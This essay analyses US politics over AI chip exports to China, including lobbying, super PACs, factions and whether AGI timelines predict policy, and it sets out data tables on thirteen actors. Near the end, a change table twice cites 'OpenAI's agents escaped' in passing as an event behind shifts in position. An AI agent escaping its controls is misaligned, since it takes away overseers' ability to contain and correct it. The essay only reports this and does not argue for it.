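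One test is to compare what each kind of company has done with what it would want if it cared only about profit.

| What the company sells | What it gains from controls | What it loses | Predicted position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips (Nvidia, AMD) | Very little | Chinese customers, who may switch to Huawei for good | Against |
| AI models (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Weaker Chinese competitors and more chips for American buyers | Very little | For |
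| Cloud computing (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) | More chips for American buyers; easier exports to friendly countries under OVERWATCH | Some foreign customers, and possible exports of chips it designs itself | Mixed |
| American chipmaking machines (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA) | Foreign competitors would face the same rules | Sales to China | Mixed |
| Allied chipmaking machines (ASML, Tokyo Electron) | Very little | Sales and repair work in China | Against |

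### Chipmakers

Nvidia and AMD have acted as the table predicts. Nvidia spent $4.95 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from $640,000 the year before, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) told congressional leaders that September that it had "serious concerns" about the GAIN AI Act. A year later, Politico reported that Nvidia and AMD were pressing the White House and senior Commerce officials to get chip provisions in the defence bill removed or softened (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*).

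CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push* (2026) describes a campaign costing nearly $10.5 million to protect the industry's sales to China. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct it through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he is a longtime board member. But Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not find $3.7 million of that total in the filings. A safer estimate of Nvidia's own spending in 2025 is about $5 million.

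Lobbying disclosures also reveal less than they seem to, because companies don't have to say which side they took. An AMD filing with the U.S. Senate, for example, names the Chip Security and GAIN AI Acts. Anthropic, which supported the GAIN AI Act, also reported lobbying on it in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

Nvidia's current sales to China are small. Roll Call reported that H200s sold there brought in less than 1% of the company's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. But even 1% would be a lot of money. Nvidia later announced data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for a single quarter, and 1% of that is more than 200 times what it spent on lobbying in all of 2025.

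Future sales probably matter more. Khawam estimates that OVERWATCH's ban on the strongest chips would close off a market worth tens of billions of dollars as new generations come out. Mills cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from about 40% in 2025 to 8% by the end of 2026, while Huawei's would reach about 50%. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell elsewhere what it can't sell in China, but it can't easily undo the growth of a large competitor. Huang makes the same argument against controls in public, so one would expect him to oppose them whether he believes it or only wants the sales.

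### Model developers

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has compared selling chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, so its position fits the prediction. OpenAI's position doesn't fit nearly as well, although it is in much the same business.

In a letter on 3 September 2026, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, asked Congress to take the OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH bills out of the defence bill. ITI's members include OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. Anthropic supports all three bills and quit ITI over the letter, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). ITI replied that its members had reached a "broad consensus" against the bills.

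ITI argued that the bills would hurt American companies in markets worldwide. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, ITI accepted that companies can have good commercial reasons to check where their chips are. But it feared that if the government required tracking, foreign buyers would suspect American technology of serving Washington and buy something else. That worry is reasonable for any company that sells abroad. Commercial interest may also explain some of the support for the Chip Security Act. Six companies that track sensitive shipments backed it, according to Perlo (2026) in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, and they would presumably get business from it.

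OpenAI's membership in ITI is only modest evidence of its own position. ITI represents 80 companies (Flynn, 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*), and ITI (2025) described an earlier letter as its members' collective view rather than any one company's. OpenAI might disagree with the letter and stay in ITI for other reasons, though Anthropic faced the same choice and left.

Google's position is easier to explain because it designs AI chips and sells cloud computing as well as building models. OpenAI's is harder because, from the table, one would have expected it to support the bills. One could say that it wants foreign governments to trust its data centres, but an explanation that can be adjusted afterwards to fit either position isn't very useful. Explanations based on timelines can be adjusted in the same way when people combine them with enough other beliefs.

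Anthropic also spends heavily on lobbying, reporting $3.1 million in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). It spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026), though that comparison excludes any lobbying Nvidia funds through trade associations. Some of Anthropic's lobbying on export controls may have concerned its own models rather than China's access to chips, since in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic itself, and its models went offline.

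Brendan Steinhauser was wrong, at least on chips, to tell the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation" (*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026).

### Cloud companies and toolmakers

Amazon and Microsoft buy enormous numbers of chips, and both backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority. Google and Meta took no position, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). Microsoft also endorsed the OVERWATCH bill. Khawam names Microsoft's cloud business, along with Amazon's, Google's and Oracle's, as likely to qualify for the bill's exemption from some export licences. Profit therefore explains Microsoft's support quite well, but on that basis we would expect Google's support too.

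The American toolmakers have commercial reasons both to oppose the MATCH Act and to support it. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together made $19 billion in revenue from China in 2025, and the bill would write restrictions on their sales into law, so a friendlier administration couldn't loosen them (Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*). But they already face stricter rules than their competitors. American companies may not service equipment in the Chinese plants that the rules cover, while ASML and Tokyo Electron may (ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*). The Office of Senator Pete Ricketts argued that allied companies were filling orders the Americans had to refuse. An American toolmaker that expected the restrictions to last anyway might well want its competitors to face them too. ASML has no such reason to support the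 bill, and the Dutch government objected to it on the company's behalf.

### Who was behind the January posts?

On 15 January 2026, the day after Trump formally approved H200 sales, conservative influencers with millions of followers began attacking the OVERWATCH Act, which had attracted little attention until then. They included Laura Loomer, Brad Parscale and Ryan Fournier. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* found about a dozen accounts making the same points in similar words. Two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Two accounts, including one of those, typed "AI" with a lowercase L instead of a capital I, a mistake that is hard to make without copying. Several described the bill as a Democratic scheme, although its sponsor and every cosponsor were Republicans.

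The similarities are strong evidence that at least some of the posts had a common source, but much weaker evidence that anyone paid for them, because activists often share talking points for free.

Model Republic suspected that Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative influencers to post, was involved. Several of the accounts had promoted films or causes linked to the firm. Johnston reported in the same publication, in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, that one of the people who attacked OVERWATCH had been a recruiter for Influenceable. Johnston said this was still not conclusive proof and that the source of any money "remains unclear".

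Nvidia is the obvious suspect because it had the most to gain, but nobody has produced a payment, a contract or a witness that connects it to the posts. The Daily Caller News Foundation (2026) also noted that there was no direct evidence of a paid campaign. Huang had publicly opposed the bill that month, saying that "one source in the government to enforce laws I think is plenty", and Brian Mast accused him of using "paid minions". Neither Nvidia nor Influenceable answered Model Republic's questions. Loomer has denied taking money for her posts in general.

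Whoever organised it got little for their trouble, since Mast's committee approved the bill almost unanimously the following week.

### Super PACs

The largest AI super PAC, Leading the Future, has raised more than $140 million in contributions and commitments. *The Influence Machine* lists its donors as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Ron Conway.

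In November 2025 it chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman running in a crowded Democratic primary for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill that set safety standards for AI. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had backfired because it gave Bores, who was nowhere near the front of the field, a famous enemy.

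Leading the Future's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, defended the group's work by pointing to China. On jobs, privacy and the protection of children, he asked whether people would rather have the United States or China "controlling that process." The group's nonprofit arm then ran advertisements asking lawmakers for AI standards that would let American companies win.

But the donors opposed Bores over a state safety law, not over his views on chip exports. A voter who took Vlasto's question seriously might conclude that America should stop selling China chips. The donors' investments explain why they want light regulation at home, and China gives them an argument for it. The investments explain little about what they want to do about China. Meta's $65 million for state elections, reported in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, likewise fits a company worried about state laws.

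The main rival network, Public First, has closer links to the chip dispute. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Carson also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which had asked Congress to keep the GAIN AI Act in the defence bill. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy group in February 2026 and named chip export controls among the policies it expected the group to support.

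It would be hard to tell from election results how much any of this mattered. Donors like to back candidates who are going to win anyway, and hardly any voters said AI decided their vote.

### Is philanthropy an interest too?

Vlasto accused Bores of acting for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who fear an AI catastrophe. Bores said his opponents were "searching for a boogeyman".

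The network behind the accusation is real. Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start CSET, the Georgetown centre that has produced much of the best research on the Chinese military's use of AI. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was also the main funder of fellowships that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so critics can point to a financial interest as well as a philanthropic one.

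The critics are right that this money matters. A foundation can influence policy without changing anyone's mind by paying people who already agree with it to work on the subject full time. A congressional office with one adviser on AI will probably hear that adviser's worries more often than anyone else's.

It doesn't explain support for chip controls well, though. People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about whether to deny China chips. CSET's findings about China's military rest on procurement notices that China published, which sceptics can read. And the idea that Washington should keep advanced processors from Chinese weapons laboratories predates CSET by several years.

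### Telling interest from belief

A company's position is good evidence of what its leaders believe only when the position hurts its business. Anthropic's support for chip controls does its business little harm. Its decision in September 2025 to stop serving Chinese-owned companies is better evidence, since an executive told the *Financial Times* that the company would lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. But the decision also benefits Anthropic commercially, because it makes its models harder for Chinese labs to copy.

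The position of laboratory staff who ask for a slowdown is harder to explain by financial interest. Many own shares in their employers, and those shares would probably be worth less if development slowed. A slowdown might protect the leading companies from newcomers, but that motive fits executives better than it fits the 267 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" anonymously, or Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic.

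Another test is whether someone supports other policies that follow from their argument. A chipmaker that opposes export controls only because they help Huawei should welcome the MATCH Act, which would make it harder for Chinese factories to produce Huawei's chips. ITI opposed MATCH along with the two bills that would restrict Nvidia's products. That might reflect the wishes of members other than Nvidia, so the test would be much more informative if Nvidia stated its own position on MATCH.

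Another way to test for commercial motives is to see whether people with nothing to sell hold the same view. Brookings is a think tank and makes no chips, but its *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued against a bill that Nvidia was fighting, and said America should invest in clean energy and attract engineers instead. On the other side, the conservative groups that lobbied House leaders for the three chip bills, such as American Compass, don't make chips or AI models either. Ricketts represents Nebraska, which has no leading chip designer or AI laboratory to protect.

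Legislators have other interests, such as donations and re-election, but on chips these don't clearly favour one side. Wealthy companies are on both sides, and voters rarely care about the issue. Nvidia's lobbying helps explain why Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill in 2025, but not why so many Republicans had supported the Act or why they then introduced three more bills.

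## Which beliefs and loyalties sort the factions, and where do timelines still matter?

Most people who argue about chips for China don't sell chips or AI models, so commercial interest can't explain their positions. The two tables below compare thirteen participants to see whether timelines explain them better. The statements are dated because several participants have changed their minds. A dash means that someone gave no view in these statements, but may still have one. Graylin represents the restraint school, although he wrote from outside the Quincy Institute.

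| Actor | When AGI arrives | Risk of losing control of AI | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Mast | — | — | Its technology companies serve its army (2026) |
| Jim Banks | — | — | Should wait behind American chip buyers (2025) |
| Elizabeth Warren | — | — | Chip sales to it endanger national security (December 2026) |
| Josh Hawley | — | Wants federal tests for it (September 2026) | Must not use American technology (2026) |
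| Steve Bannon | Enormous change is coming; no date (2025) | AI "must be stopped" (2025) | Quarantine AI from its ruling party (September 2026) |
| Bernie Sanders | — | Serious enough to need a treaty (September 2026) | A partner for that treaty (September 2026) |
| David Sacks | No rapid take-off in sight (August 2025) | "Becoming a panic" (September 2026) | A rival in a race (June 2026) |
| Sriram Krishnan | Not imminent (August 2025); next 18 months to two years critical (July 2026) | AI brings new risks, best met with more technology (July 2026) | A rival in a race that is America's to lose (July 2026) |
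| Jensen Huang | — | — | Chip limits help its chipmakers (December 2026) |
| Dario Amodei | A "country of geniuses" in a year or two (June 2026) | High enough that companies must slow down (September 2026) | Democracies must stay ahead of it (January 2026) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI takes over AI research in 2027 (November 2026) | More likely than not under current conditions (July 2026) | A partner for a verified slowdown (July 2026) |
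| AI Now Institute | Probably not close (2025) | Extinction claims are "unsubstantiated" (November 2026) | Companies use the race to avoid rules (2023) |
| Graylin | — | Superintelligence should wait until both countries can manage it (2026) | A partner (2026) |

The second table has their loyalties, interests and policies.

| Actor | Party or office | Commercial stake | Chip exports to China | Domestic regulation |
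|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mast | Republican | None apparent | Ban the strongest, let Congress review others (December 2025) | — |
| Banks | Republican | None apparent | Serve American buyers first (2025) | — |
| Warren | Democrat | None apparent | Limit them by law (September 2026) | — |
| Hawley | Republican | None apparent | Stop them (2026) | Make companies liable for reckless design (September 2026) |
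| Bannon | Former Trump strategist | None apparent | "No chips" (September 2026) | Test and approve powerful models before release (May 2026) |
| Sanders | Independent, sits with Democrats | None apparent | — | Ban superintelligence (September 2026) |
| Sacks | Trump adviser | Technology investor | Allow more (2025) | Don't restrict access to new models (June 2026) |
| Krishnan | Trump adviser until June 2026 | Former partner at Andreessen Horowitz | Maximise American market share (September 2025) | No AI regulator, but an early look at a few models (July 2026) |
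| Huang | None | Runs Nvidia | Allow more (December 2026) | — |
| Amodei | None | Runs Anthropic | Stop them (September 2026) | Legal limits on the pace of development (November 2026) |
| Kokotajlo | None | None apparent | Enforce the controls or repeal them (July 2026) | Industry-wide pause (November 2026) |
| AI Now | None | None apparent | Controls are a favour to leading AI companies (2025) | Stricter rules on present harms (2025) |
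| Graylin | None | Career in US–China technology business | Restrict only for genuine military threats (2026) | — |

Only six of the thirteen have said anything about when AGI will arrive. Bannon, Amodei and Kokotajlo expect enormous change soon, while Sacks, Krishnan and AI Now doubted it in 2025. Four of the six take the side on chips expected under the sorting thesis, but Kokotajlo and AI Now don't. Guessing each side by coin toss would get at least four right about a third of the time.

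Timelines predict views on domestic regulation slightly better. All three who expect big changes soon want stricter rules. Of the three who doubt this, Sacks and Krishnan oppose strict rules, while AI Now wants them.

### Three pairs

Amodei and Kokotajlo have similar timelines and different policies, but by November 2026 they had moved closer on domestic regulation. Amodei's latest proposals come with a delay to Anthropic's own training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. His other proposals, which Mowshowitz lists, include risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside the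 companies.

Earlier that month, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post that Kokotajlo co-wrote, had called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Someone who thinks alignment will take many years would consider a 90-day wait very short, even if it is long for a company in a hurry. Amodei and Kokotajlo also still differ on selling chips to China. Amodei firmly opposes it, and Kokotajlo has no strong opinion.

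Jim Banks and Amodei want similar chip policies for different reasons. Banks's GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority for scarce chips, while Amodei fears that AI will give one country a decisive strategic advantage. If chip supply caught up with demand, there would be little reason left for the GAIN AI Act, but Amodei would have the same reason to deny China chips. If AI stopped improving, Amodei's reason would be much weaker, while Banks could still favor American customers.

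Krishnan and the AI Now Institute both thought in 2025 that talk of imminent AGI did harm. AI Now complained that such talk gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while today's AI affects people's lives. The two also share a complaint about export controls. In a July 2026 recording of the legal podcast Law, disrupted, Krishnan said the Biden administration had focused purely on existential risks and made it very hard for allies to get American technology. AI Now thinks talk of existential risk fed "increasingly aggressive export-control regimes".

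From that shared starting point, Krishnan wants to "let Silicon Valley cook", a phrase he borrowed from Sacks, while AI Now wants to regulate it. The difference comes from their disagreement about whether the companies deserve trust, not from their forecasts.

### Which beliefs predict which policies?

A person's view of China predicts their position on chips fairly well. Eight of the thirteen want to beat China or hold it back, and six of those eight would limit or stop chip sales. The other two, Sacks and Krishnan, think America wins by selling. None of the four who favour cooperation or reject the idea of a race is campaigning for tighter controls. But this evidence is partly circular, since the table infers Banks's view of China from his chip bill, and a politician who wants to stop sales has an incentive to describe China as a threat.

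Hostility to China predicts almost nothing about a person's views on domestic AI regulation. Hawley and Krishnan both want to beat China, but Hawley wants to make companies liable for reckless AI, while Krishnan doesn't want an AI regulator. Axios observed in September 2025 that people could use the race with China to support almost any position.

Views on domestic regulation depend more on trust in the AI companies. Hawley, Bannon, Sanders and AI Now distrust them and want more rules, while Sacks and Krishnan mostly trust them and want fewer. This split is closer to an ideological one than anything else in the table, though it doesn't follow the usual division between left and right. Amodei doesn't fit it, because he runs one of the companies and is asking Congress to restrict it. Trust also doesn't explain views on chip controls, since Warren and AI Now are about equally suspicious of large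 companies but only Warren is fighting for the controls.

Worry about alignment predicts support for domestic regulation about as well as distrust does. Everyone who fears losing control of AI and has taken a position on domestic rules wants some kind of limit or test. AI Now is again the exception, because it wants strict rules but dismisses claims that AI could cause extinction. Worry about alignment also helps explain why Sanders and Kokotajlo want a deal with Beijing, although Bannon shares much of their fear and doesn't want one. It doesn't explain why Mast and Warren support chip controls, since neither mentions alignment when arguing for them.

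Party is a poor guide to views on selling chips to China. Mast, Banks and Hawley are Republicans who disagree with the Republican president's advisers on the issue, and Warren, a Democrat, agrees with the three legislators. Commercial interest explains Huang's and Amodei's positions well, but it doesn't explain the legislators' positions at all. Even chip sellers don't always take the position that best suits their business. Lisa Su, who runs AMD, said at the same Axios event where Amodei spoke that her company's most advanced chips "should be export controlled", though she also wanted to get American technology out into the world.

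A person's job seems to affect who they think should decide. Mast's bill would give Congress, and his own committee in particular, a say over chip sales, while Sacks, then in the White House, endorsed the complaint that the bill attacked presidential authority. Jobs may also explain why the Trump administration began to hold back new models, which is surprising given its ideology. Krishnan recalled Vice President JD Vance asking who would protect a water treatment plant in Indiana from AI hackers. An official who will be blamed if the water stops has good reason to want new models checked first, whatever he thinks about regulation. But the job isn't the whole explanation, since Krishnan went on defending these checks after he left government, and Sacks attacked them after leaving his job as AI czar.

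### Chips, rules and diplomacy are separate questions

Amodei sides with Mast and Bannon on chips, but on domestic regulation he is much closer to Hawley than to Krishnan. On diplomacy he has moved partway towards Kokotajlo, since he now wants to coordinate with authoritarian governments where possible. Calling him only a hawk or only a safety advocate would misdescribe at least one of these positions.

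Bannon and Sanders agree that government should restrain the AI companies but disagree about whether to work with Xi Jinping. Sanders and Graylin would cooperate with China, but Graylin wants America to spread ordinary AI quickly, while Sanders would pause the most advanced systems.

Krishnan differs again on diplomacy, accepting some international coordination as long as neither China nor a foreign regulator is in charge of it. He told the podcast that it would be a very bad idea to hand America's lead to bureaucrats in another country. But he praised a proposal by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for an industry body to oversee the few models with dangerous hacking or biological abilities. Krishnan compared it to Hollywood studios setting up their own film ratings to keep the government out. He would let companies in allied countries take part.

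These differences let politicians build a majority for one policy without settling the others. Ted Cruz told the Axios event in September 2025 that beating China should come before regulating AI safety, because the winner's values will dominate AI. A year later he was helping to draft a proposal to let the federal government block unsafe models, which didn't require him to change his mind about China.

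### Other maps of the factions

Several writers have tried to sort the American right on AI, and none of them does it mainly by timeline. Woolf places Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, Peter Thiel and allies such as Cruz in a technology camp, and Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Tucker Carlson in a nationalist populist one. Woolf notes that the camps also fight about immigration, since the technology camp wants skilled foreign workers and the populists don't. That is evidence that the quarrel has roots outside AI. But Mast and Banks, who are neither technologists nor leaders of the populist revolt, have no obvious place in this scheme.

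Mitchell solves that problem by treating national security as its own coalition, alongside the accelerationists, the populists and the pro-family groups. This grouping fits the chip votes better and separates parents' worries about chatbots from workers' worries about jobs, although the same person can easily have both.

In an essay for the online magazine UnHerd, AI policy researcher Hausenloy (2025) divides the Trump coalition into accelerationists, national security hawks and the populist right, then splits the hawks in two. Some want to "Accelerate America" by removing permit requirements and regulations, and perhaps by starting a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Others want to "Obstruct China" with export controls, secrecy about training methods and penalties for sharing them. In his account, the most extreme members of this second group would give up American superintelligence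 in return for a verified agreement that China won't build it either.

Hausenloy argues that the more officials see AI itself as dangerous, the more they prefer obstruction to acceleration. This argument is about alignment risk, and it explains the positions of Amodei and Kokotajlo well. It explains Mast's less well, because his case for obstructing China is based on weapons.

His essay appeared in April 2025, so some of its predictions can now be tested. He expected accelerationists to call for guardrails once the security risks became obvious, but only superficial ones. Krishnan's offer of a few days' notice to the government comes close to that. The administration went further by making Anthropic suspend two models. Hausenloy also expected populists to fear a cold war with China and reject military escalation. Toscano's dislike of the race partly fits this prediction. Bannon's quarantine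 doesn't seem to reflect a fear of cold war, although refusing to sell chips isn't a military act.

All three schemes cover mainly the right, so they leave out Warren, Sanders and AI Now. A scheme covering both parties would have to show that Warren, the senator who most wants to stop Nvidia's sales to China, and Sanders, who most wants a treaty with China, both caucus with the Democrats.

### Where the sorting thesis works

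The thesis best fits officials and technologists whose arguments start from AGI. Hausenloy quotes Jake Sullivan warning in January 2025 that "the next few years" would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed. Sullivan, who had helped impose the chip controls, was plainly thinking about both timelines and the race with China.

Sacks also argued from a forecast. His August 2025 post, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), argued against a rapid take-off on the grounds that the leading models had similar benchmark scores, models were becoming more specialised, and companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought shouldn't be possible if one of them had a self-improving AI. If no company was about to reach AGI far ahead of the others, competing for customers made sense. Krishnan's use of market share to measure success fits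 the same reasoning.

Sullivan and the two Trump advisers made different forecasts and chose different policies, which fits the thesis. It is much less clear that the forecasts caused the policies. The Trump administration had already repealed the diffusion rule in May 2025 and reversed its ban on the H20 in July. Sacks and Krishnan made their best-known statements against imminent AGI in August, after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people. They may have believed it all along. But people have a motive to believe forecasts that support the policies they already favor, whether they want to sell chips and think AGI is far away or fear China and think it's close.

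Sullivan and Sacks also differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of timelines. Sullivan is a Democratic foreign-policy official and Sacks is a Republican technology investor, so they would probably disagree about export controls even if they agreed about AGI.

### What changed in 2026?

If timelines drive policy, policy should change when timelines do. In the spring, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts for AI that could replace a company's programmers forward by more than a year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change in August. The next big change came on 10 November. METR, a group that measures AI abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was responsible for most of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues calculated that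 AI's contribution alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November.

All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

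The Trump administration's main policy change came between the spring and November forecasts. In February 2025, Vance told a Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the future. By May 2026, the administration was considering government review of new models before release, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The reason was Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was so good at finding ways to hack software that the White House opposed letting more than about 50 companies use it. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models.

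The change did not go smoothly. Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed a letter asking the president to test and approve the most powerful models (Axios (2026)). Days later, technology billionaires talked Trump out of an executive order, Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. According to Krishnan, the order Trump eventually issued ruled out a licensing regime. Yet in June the government forced Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and its consumer version, Fable 5, and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages.

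This split the supporters of fast AI development. Sacks had already given up his post as AI czar for a seat on the president's science and technology council. He wrote that Trump had been right a year earlier to be "pro-innovation" and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Some investors and executives had a narrower complaint, accepting regulation but wanting clear rules instead of model-by-model decisions. Krishnan left the White House at the end of June, as Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) had reported he would, and a month later he defended the checks as reasonable.

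Krishnan is a useful test of whether beliefs and loyalties sort the factions better than timelines do, because his language about AI changed. In 2025 he said events had disproved the idea that AGI was imminent. In July 2026 he said that "we are riding this exponent" and that the next 18 months to two years would be critical, though he didn't say AGI was near. He still wanted no regulator and no international authority. He talked about getting American technology to allies but didn't say whether he would now sell China fewer chips, so it is unclear whether his position on those sales has changed.

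Sacks's position hardly changed. In January he warned that pessimism could make America lose the race (Fortune, 2026). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in September, after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated". "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). A forecast from people at AI companies that AGI will come sooner won't persuade Sacks, who thinks they are playing politics, or AI Now, which thinks they are selling something.

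Some evidence also supported Sacks. He had named leapfrogging between the companies as a sign that none was pulling far ahead in the race to AGI, and in June Box's chief executive, Aaron Levie, was still describing "constant leapfrogging". But METR's estimate weakens Sacks's argument, because AI that speeds up AI research is the beginning of the process he said wasn't happening, even if several companies manage it at once.

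| Who | Question | Earlier position | Later position | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump administration | New models | Ended safety-testing requirements (January 2025) | Held back Anthropic and OpenAI models (June 2026) | Mythos showed unusual hacking ability |
| Trump administration | Chips for China | Case-by-case review of H200 sales (January 2026) | The same, plus limits on renting chips (November 2026) | The Nvidia scandal |
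| Cruz | Domestic rules | Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Federal power to block unsafe models (September 2026) | Mythos; OpenAI's agents escaped |
| Amodei | Pace of development | Build powerful AI quickly (2024) | Slow down (September 2026) | OpenAI's agents escaped; AI progress sped up |
| Sacks | Domestic rules | Against (2025) | Against (September 2026) | All of the above |
| Congressional leaders | Chip bills | Dropped GAIN AI (December 2025) | Agreed to attach three bills to the defence bill (December 2026) | Lopsided committee votes, then the Nvidia scandal |

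Almost everyone who changed position did so on domestic rules, after seeing what AI could already do. Only Amodei gave the speed of progress as a main reason. The administration may have shortened its timeline without announcing it, since Mythos arguably gave everyone reason to. But if the sorting thesis were right, a shorter timeline would also have led the administration to tighten chip controls, and it mostly didn't.

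Platformer expected that tightening because Sacks had been a leading advocate of looser controls and his side was losing influence. Instead, the administration kept its policy on H200s, and in late November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the existing restrictions were the right ones. The one new limit, on renting chips to Chinese companies, followed the Nvidia scandal.

Voters may have had more to do with the accelerationists' troubles than AGI forecasts did. In spring 2026, Leicht argued in *Failing the Future* that the accelerationists were losing ground because they had no answer to populist anger about AI before the 2028 primaries. Weigel had quoted Toscano in November 2025 blaming the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy on an adviser who represented Big Tech. Neither explanation depends on anyone changing their mind about AGI.

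In Congress, the chip bills won their major committee votes in January and March, before either of the major changes in the forecasts. Leaders agreed to attach them to the defence bill only after the Nvidia scandal had made it politically embarrassing to support the company. The new forecast came in the same month as the scandal, so we can't tell from the dates alone which one led to the agreement. But Tim Scott, whose consent the sponsors still needed, talked about national security at his hearing and didn't mention AGI.

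### What thirteen cases can't settle

These thirteen people and organisations were hand-picked, most because they're prominent or seemed hard to explain. Someone defending the sorting thesis could pick thirteen others, mostly from AI companies and think tanks, and would probably find a closer match between timelines and chip policy. The four out of six above is therefore not an estimate for Washington as a whole.

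Some entries also depend on judgement. Bannon counts as expecting change soon although he gave no date, and Krishnan would move to a different column if his July 2026 remarks replaced his 2025 ones. Because there are only six people, reclassifying one changes the result a lot.

A better test would be to survey a few hundred people who work on AI policy, all on the same day and with the same questions. They would first give a date for AGI, a probability that humans lose control of it, and an estimate of how quickly China could copy an American breakthrough. Then they would say which policies they favor on chips, domestic rules and a treaty. Repeating the survey with the same people a year later would show whether those whose forecasts changed had also changed their policy views.
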